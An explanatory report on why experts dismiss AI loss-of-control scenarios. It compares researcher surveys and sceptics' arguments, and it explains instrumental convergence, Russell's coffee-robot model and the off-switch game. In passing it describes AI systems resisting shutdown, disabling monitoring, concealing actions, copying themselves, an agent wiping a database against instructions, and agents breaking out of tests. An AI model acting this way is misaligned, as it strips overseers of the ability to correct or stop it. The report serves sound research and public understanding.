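# Why experts dismiss loss-of-control scenarios for AI, and how far to trust them

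## What loss of control means and what it is to dismiss it

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems come to act outside human direction and people cannot bring them back under it. Specialists disagree about whether this could happen at all. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, told journalists in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world is mere science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In an interview with Forlini earlier that month, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Four weeks after the Seoul event, Paul Christiano began a lecture in Toronto by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcript in Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful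 thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Credentials do not settle the disagreement, because both LeCun and Christiano have strong ones. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Forlini describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An outsider who hears LeCun say that loss of control will not happen has to decide how much weight to give his confidence. As shorthand, this report calls LeCun a sceptic and Christiano a concerned expert, and uses "dismissal" for a sceptic's verdict that the risk is nil, tiny, remote or not worth discussing.

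Christiano and LeCun are also closer than the quotations suggest, because both thought the next three years would probably pass without a catastrophic loss of control. In September Christiano put the chance of one at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), and called both figures personal judgements. He and LeCun disagree about whether the chance is 15% or close to zero, and a 15% chance would be reason enough to act.

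### What the term covers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to shape, gives the definition with the broadest international backing. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This excludes a system that obediently helps a terrorist design a pathogen, which is misuse because someone still controls the system. It also excludes ordinary malfunctions, because an engineer can fix them quickly.

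That clause is new in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition of the same report referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery was hard but feasible counted. The 2026 wording includes them if recovery would be extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering any risk from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, it would cover a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include anything so minor, since the same code requires a significant effect on the European market.

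*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this literature never defines control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they depend on, and such losses have long been possible. This is a useful corrective, but it makes the term so broad that almost nobody would deny that loss of control is possible. LeCun and Christiano disagree about loss of control in a sense much closer to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

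### Active and passive loss

In an active loss of control, a system works against the people overseeing it. It might disable monitoring, conceal what it is doing, copy itself to other machines or resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Much of the disagreement among experts is about which of these conditions future systems will meet. Active loss of control requires all three together, so a sceptic only has to be right that one of them will reliably fail.

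Newcomers usually find the propensity hardest to believe, because they see no reason why a program that people wrote would work against them. The usual answer starts from alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour fits the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A system can be misaligned without any malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. They had trained it to do what they wanted, but it drew the wrong general lesson from the examples. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. That training rewarded the wrong thing, because the evaluators' approval was an imperfect stand-in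 for correctness.

On this account, a misdirected goal becomes dangerous through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. An agent that has been switched off, for example, can't achieve any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger with an advanced AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and ends up converting the Earth into paper-clip factories. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* retells this story alongside the view of Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at the firm SentinelOne, that such doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". The coin experiment gives some support to the idea that goals can go astray, but none to the further claim that a system with a stray goal would seek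 power.

Passive loss needs no such step. People hand over decisions, one sensible delegation at a time, until they can no longer take them back. Suppose a tax authority lets an AI system assess returns, then set audit priorities, then draft the rules. The system never rebels, but ten years later the officials who knew how to do the work have retired, and switching it off would stop the state's revenue. Chin and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and others in which the economy, culture and states each drift away from human preferences this way, because incentives keep favouring the next delegation. Bengio and colleagues confine their section on loss of control to the active kind and treat over-reliance elsewhere, as a risk to human autonomy. An expert who says that machines have no desire to dominate anyone is therefore addressing only active loss.

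### How bad it would have to be

Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has started).

| Degree | Harm | Containment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some damage or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Easy and cheap | An agent makes a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest offer |
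| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull machines offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Impossible | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data was a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The figure in the table is adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper.

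They arrived at these degrees by searching 130 works for scenarios. Forty works described a loss of control, but only 12 of those were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell in the bounded range, including engineered pandemics, a large war and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four ended in extinction. The method is rough because it uses economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, so the two cannot vary independently. Extinction may also be over-represented because its cost is easy to calculate. The count covers what people have written about, so it doesn't show which scenarios are likely. It does show that people who write concretely about loss of control more often than not describe something humanity survives.

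Extinction is therefore a narrower claim than loss of control. Extinction by this route requires a loss of control, but a loss of control need not end in extinction, so extinction by this route can never be the more probable of the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives loss of control a 10% chance this century and thinks one such case in ten would end in extinction. The expert can truthfully say that extinction by this route has a 1% chance, and a listener may conclude that the whole subject is negligible, even though the same expert sees a 10% chance of disaster.

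Christiano's "takeover" fits none of the three degrees well, because it is worse than the bounded cases but need not involve extinction. He means that AI systems control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many deaths are reasonably likely, but in the lecture that Wiblin published he adds that even a takeover that killed nobody would end human self-determination. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain.

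### Four things a dismissal can mean

People who say "that will not happen" may hold any of at least four different beliefs, and evidence that would disprove one of them may not disprove the others.

A sceptic may hold that loss of control is impossible because people built these machines and will always be able to stop them. A single course of events in which every step is feasible refutes this, however improbable the whole. But such a counterexample establishes little, since most things that could happen never do. LeCun made a claim of impossibility in Seoul, though it was narrower than the headline. As 박 reports his remarks, he argued that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman AI that rules humanity cannot suddenly appear, which doesn't rule out a slow loss of control.

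Others accept that loss of control is possible but put its probability near zero, and they no more plan for it than for an asteroid strike next year. To refute them, a critic must show that the probability exceeds the level they regard as negligible, so they have to name that level and a period. The period matters because a risk of one in a thousand per year, if it stays constant, comes to almost 10% over a century. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). A concerned expert could agree with him and still expect a bounded loss of control by 2035.

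A third belief is that loss of control may be possible one day, but not with anything we know how to build. LeCun holds this belief too. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and speaks of a "huge gap" between systems that understand language and systems that understand the real world. Faster progress than he expects would refute him, and so would evidence that a system can escape control without understanding the physical world well. Even if he is right about the gap, it justifies inaction only if preparing takes less time than closing the gap. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the systems that existed then posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation.

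The last belief is that there is no proper claim to assess, because it is unclear what the 10% refers to or how it was measured. Huang comes close to this when he says of Hinton's estimate of a 10% or greater risk, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." To answer the objection, one would have to describe the outcome precisely enough that observers could agree on whether it had occurred, and then show that forecasts of such outcomes are informative. Hinton replied, as Geo News reports it, that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. That is true, and it counts against "virtually no chance" as much as against 10%. Christiano also conceded the point, telling his audience that any number expresses somebody's subjective opinion.

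Subjective probabilities can still be checked to some extent for calibration, which is how closely they match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Superforecasters are generalists who have proved accurate on short-range questions in scored tournaments. They typically start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases. It is hard to choose that class for an AI takeover, and Christiano says outright that there is none to consult. New technologies and species displaced by cleverer species, for example, would give very different base rates.

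### Answering the claim that the expert made

Experts' statements usually mix these beliefs. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News in *What are the top threats posed by AI* that he had not "seen a compelling argument of how it could materially happen". He could mean that the chance is negligible or that the case is unproven. His stated reason, a shortage of computing power and good data, suggests a judgement about timing. He also called it "more plausible" that a malevolent person would use AI to make a biological weapon. Das thinks AI may do enormous harm, so quoting him as unworried about AI in general misreports him.

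The most common error in this dispute, made by both camps, is replying to a claim the expert did not make. In Forlini's article, for example, the headline applies LeCun's "zero concerns" to human extinction, but the text applies the phrase to the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of tests, which LeCun calls "totally preventable". These are separate claims, so citing the incidents does not refute his view on extinction, and the next incident could be preventable without anyone preventing it. Sceptics make the same mistake when they answer a warning about a takeover by saying that humanity will survive. Before weighing any dismissal, it helps to write down which outcome the speaker denies, by what date, and whether the speaker thinks it impossible or merely unlikely. If the quotation omits any of these, the reader should not assume the version that is easiest to attack.

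Once the claim is clear, we check how many experts share the dismissal and why, whether their reasons hold, and whether the speaker is in a position to know. We then consider the record of past dismissals and scored forecasts, how much "I cannot see how" counts as evidence, and what probability should result. We apply the same checks to experts who raise the alarm.

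## How many experts dismiss it, and the reasons they give

The people running large surveys of AI researchers have asked about extinction, about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about whatever worries researchers most, but none have simply asked whether people will lose control of AI. The share of researchers who seem sceptical depends on the question, and on several measures it is about four in ten. A smaller share rule out the worst outcomes completely, and hardly any say they have no worries about AI.

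The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round, which was sent to everyone the team could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London (UCL), put an open question to a larger sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked a much smaller group which arguments they accept. The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel.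 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its ninth wave.

| Survey | Fieldwork | People analysed | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts' next round (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | Median 10% |
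| O'Donovan and colleagues | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 | About 4% | Greatest single worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 43% think catastrophic risks overstated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Standing panel | – | Probability that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

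O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 they invited.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts asks each researcher one of three questions, chosen at random. Grace lists the wordings in *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the survey. One asks how likely advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another adds a limit of 100 years. The third, which is the closest to loss of control, asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to the same outcome, so it still leaves out any loss of control that doesn't end in extinction or such disempowerment.

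In 2023, 51% of the researchers who received the control question gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The share was 47% for the general question and 41% for the 100-year version, both with a median of 5%. Logically, researchers should have given the control question a lower probability than the general one, because AI could also destroy humanity while somebody was still directing it. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture, but a four-point gap between two random groups of this size could also be chance.

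Medians are a poor guide to how many people dismiss the risk, but another question in the same survey is more useful. Grace and colleagues asked every participant to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Their example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction. Of the participants, 58% gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%, so 42% gave it less. Since 64% gave some probability to both extremes, at most 36% gave the extremely bad outcome zero. The true share is probably lower, because the 36% includes people who gave zero only to the extremely good outcome.

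Asked how far concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% of the same researchers said almost entirely and 44% said to a large extent. Someone who quoted only that result could report that most AI researchers think the worry is confused. The two answers are compatible, since a researcher can think that most people worry for bad reasons and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

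By December 2024 the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Concern probably rose by much less than the median did. Respondents like round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then it jumps. Portfolio reports that, across all three wordings, 51% gave at least 10% in the new round. Pooling the 2023 figures in the same way gives about 47%, so a rise of roughly four percentage points was enough to double the median. The new round also had a lower response rate, and its organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

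Older polls found more scepticism. In a 2019 poll, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance. In 2022 another team asked computational linguistics researchers whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. This is the best evidence for the view that most experts dismiss the danger, but it comes from 327 people out of a target population of 6,323, in one subfield, before the release of ChatGPT. "Plausible" is also vague, so someone who thought the chance was 3% might well have disagreed.

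Quotations from eminent individuals are a worse guide than any of these surveys. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. A sceptic could just as easily find twelve well-qualified people who disagree.

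### Why UCL's 3% and AI Impacts' 5% do not conflict

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the people they analysed, 3,718 answered, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was well down the list at 3.4%. The team presents this as a corrective to a public debate that a few powerful voices dominate.

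This result does not refute AI Impacts, although readers have taken it that way, because the two percentages measure different things. UCL's 3% is a share of people, while AI Impacts' 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with fake news. If 97 name fake news as their greatest worry and three name extinction, UCL's method yields 3% and AI Impacts' method yields 5%.

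AI Impacts' survey respondents show this pattern. In December 2024, 83% of them thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 46% and 43% said the same about two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. Yet in the same round, their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment reached 10%.

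UCL's category of existential risk also covers only part of the worry about control. The team coded "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Each answer could receive up to three codes, so the figures may overlap, and the share of researchers whose greatest worry fell under at least one of the three headings is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

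The survey is good evidence that extinction is not a main worry for most AI researchers. It is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In it, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual work, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team did not define the term, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Few respondents dismissed AI altogether, since only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them and 5.1% were most worried about hype.

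Researchers disagree about the danger of AI partly because they disagree about whether AGI will be built. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

### Objections to AI Impacts' questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and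 said that the way to get useful answers was to fund research into each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

Others distrusted the sample or the funding. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Critics also noted that AI Impacts got some of its funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk.

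Grace answered in the magazine that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In a later reply she defended the method in detail. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics can have quit partway through. Half of the participants saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Most importantly, activists can't have produced the result, because respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

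Dietterich is right that one question assumes superior machines will arrive, but the three questions about extinction don't, and the answers to them were at least as high. His doubt that respondents analyzed the subject carefully is harder to answer, and Grace's best evidence against bias supports it. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give 5%, the figure may be little more than a small round number that people choose when they can't rule something out.

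An experiment by Karger and others strengthens this worry. They showed college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI came out nearly a million times lower than with the usual format. Grace replies that only one study has found this. She adds that a person who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that AI researchers who had thought more about the matter gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that 5% is more accurate than 0.5%, and Grace calls the survey answers rough estimates. She mainly uses the answers to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and they do refute it.

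Wording has an even clearer effect on dates. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sceptics can cite the occupation dates to say that most of the field thinks human-level AI is a lifetime away, while concerned experts can cite the task dates to say that most of the field expects it within a generation.

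### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The LEAP panel avoids some of this vagueness by forecasting for defined scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

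The median expert put that chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous AI would be at each pace and still give overall estimates several times apart, only because one expects slower progress.

None of these figures is a probability of losing control. The panel's estimate would have to include misuse on that scale, but not a takeover that killed nobody. The 2% could therefore be higher or lower than the probability the median expert would give for loss of control.

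The same people think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

A different panel seems far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% under business as usual, counting as catastrophic more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would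 be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it is hard to reconcile with the LEAP panel, which gave at most a one-in-four chance of even a 50-death or $100 billion event by 2031. Rating risks one at a time may inflate the estimates. The list also includes power centralisation and false information, which are very different from loss of control.

Researchers' views on policy are a poor guide to whether they expect a loss of control, since they could want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said that faster global progress in AI would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% preferred slower progress. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured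 slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The second result concerns frontier AI rather than AI progress in general, so the difference need not mean that researchers changed their minds.

### The reasons experts give

The best list of reasons comes from interviews in 2022, when the researcher Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI experts and asked for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews and used Claude, a language model, to extract the objections and counterarguments. He turned the nine most common into statements for his 111 respondents to rate. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so the list may miss reasons that have become common since.

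Two of the statements express general scepticism. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. (Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.) But 77% also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, because whether someone thinks the risks are overstated depends on what claims they have heard. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% can fairly say that a colleague who puts it at 99% overstates it.

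The scepticism was also mild. Respondents rated their agreement that the risks are overstated on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, but they were only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

The most familiar of the more specific reasons is that AI is a tool. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35% that we can always just turn them off if they behave badly. One respondent wrote that today's language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". But 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. Grace and colleagues found similar doubt about whether AI would seek power in 2023, when they asked how likely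 it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

Others think nobody knows how to build the kind of AI that would be dangerous. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In their written comments, several of Field's respondents criticized extending trend lines. One argued that extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually lead us to predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

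Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Other experts say there is nothing definite to assess. Van Erven, for example, asked for a mechanism. One of Field's respondents dismissed the passage Field had given them to read: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

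And some experts simply care more about other harms. For one respondent the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another feared slow structural damage from inequality, fake news and autonomous weapons more than any rogue AI, which comes close to describing a passive loss of control. Few went so far as to call safety research a nuisance: 17% agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time. (The ninth statement, that some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, drew 57% but has little to do with control.)

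| Reason for dismissing loss of control | Support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool that people can switch off | 37% expect no goals of its own, 35% rely on the off switch (Field) | Passive loss, where people can no longer afford to switch it off |
| Dangerous AI is far off, or needs methods nobody has | 42% say too far away; only 27% think existing methods suffice (Field) | What happens once it arrives, and whether there will be time to prepare |
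| Society would step in first | Some LEAP forecasters; no percentage | A loss of control that comes without warning, or too fast for governments |
| The claim is vague or unsupported | Van Erven and some of Field's respondents; no percentage | Whether the risk is large or small |
| Other harms deserve the attention | Only 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | The probability of losing control |

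An expert who dismisses these scenarios because they care more about inequality may not be denying the risk. Evidence could not show that this priority is mistaken, though it could show that a sceptic is wrong about the off switch or about how soon AGI will arrive.

People tend to hold several of these reasons together. Field found that respondents who saw future AI as a tool were also more likely to trust that it could be switched off and to call the risks overstated, and that they tended to know less about safety research. He also had everyone read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that never mentioned existential risk. The texts changed opinions at most slightly, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Reading one short text is a weak test of whether people are open to changing their minds. Still,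 a sceptic who loses the argument about switching AI off may go on dismissing the risk for one of the other reasons.

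## The argument that AI is a tool that can be switched off

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might control thinking machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He still found the prospect of such machines worrying, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recall in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Today's sceptics go further, saying that people will be able to stop a misbehaving machine and that it will have no reason to resist.

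### The sceptics' four premises

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the best short statement of this view in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier, in a book extract that appeared as Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Drives for survival and dominance come from evolution, and AI systems did not evolve.
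2. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals. It does not supply a wish to rule, or any other goal.
3. Designers choose a machine's goals, so they can choose harmless ones.
4. If a machine misbehaves anyway, people can stop it.

LeCun and Zador support the claim about evolution with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Dominance seems to be linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. Pinker compares the fear of intelligent machines to a fear that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

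As an example of stopping a machine, Pinker cites the film *2001*, in which an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. He argues that without human cooperation, even a machine that wanted power would be a helpless brain in a vat. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who argues that an AI that had just designed a faster chip for itself would still need someone to build the factory, supply the energy and ship in the materials.

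The first two premises are strong, and most concerned experts could accept them. The second is also half of the standard argument for worrying. Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. LeCun and Pinker find this reassuring because a highly intelligent machine could have harmless goals, while Bostrom finds it alarming because intelligence would not prevent a machine from having harmful ones.

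The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismisses the danger for nearly the opposite reason. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she argues that human intelligence is a single system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from reasoning. A machine with general intelligence would therefore develop its goals by living in human society, and common sense and social judgement would temper them. She repeated the point in Quanta Magazine in 2022, writing in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until people insert them.

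If Mitchell is right, nobody will build a superintelligence that single-mindedly makes paper clips. But designers also won't be able to simply choose a machine's goals, which LeCun and Pinker's argument assumes they can do. Since the two arguments can't both be right, they should not be counted as independent reasons for calm. Mitchell also admits she can't prove her view. Humans are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has studied, and a human upbringing has not kept all of them from seeking power over others.

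Pinker also argues that the paper-clip story refutes itself. It requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. He is right that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But he also insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and by the same reasoning, a machine could understand what people want and still not be disposed to do it.

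### How a machine without instincts could resist shutdown

According to the instrumental convergence argument, machines could resist shutdown even though they have no survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the argument to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who observed that staying in operation is a subgoal of most objectives. Russell makes the same point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

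Russell put the point to LeCun and Zador in a 2019 public exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said that the robot's best strategy necessarily includes pressing the button.

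Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. A robot that maximises reward will press the button even though the gain is only 0.01, because nothing else in the model has any value.

Zador replied that attacking people in the real world is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation or a penalty added by its designers would reduce the robot's reward by more than 0.01, the robot does better to leave the button alone. Zador also doubted that killing is a natural solution even for an all-powerful robot, which could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He had the stronger argument on this point, because people would have lost control of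 the robot even if it never hurt anyone.

Russell's model describes a perfect maximiser with one fixed goal. It doesn't show how real systems behave or whether anybody will build such a machine. But it does show that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises, even if both are true. A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct or wish to dominate, so the sceptic's argument depends on designers choosing goals well and on people being able to stop a machine when the designers choose badly.

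### When a machine would let people switch it off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a kind of goal that would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot has three options for an action it is considering. It can act immediately, without consulting the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows whether the action would be good for her.

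Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and she never makes mistakes, she will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot loses nothing when she switches it off, because she does so only when the action would have done harm.

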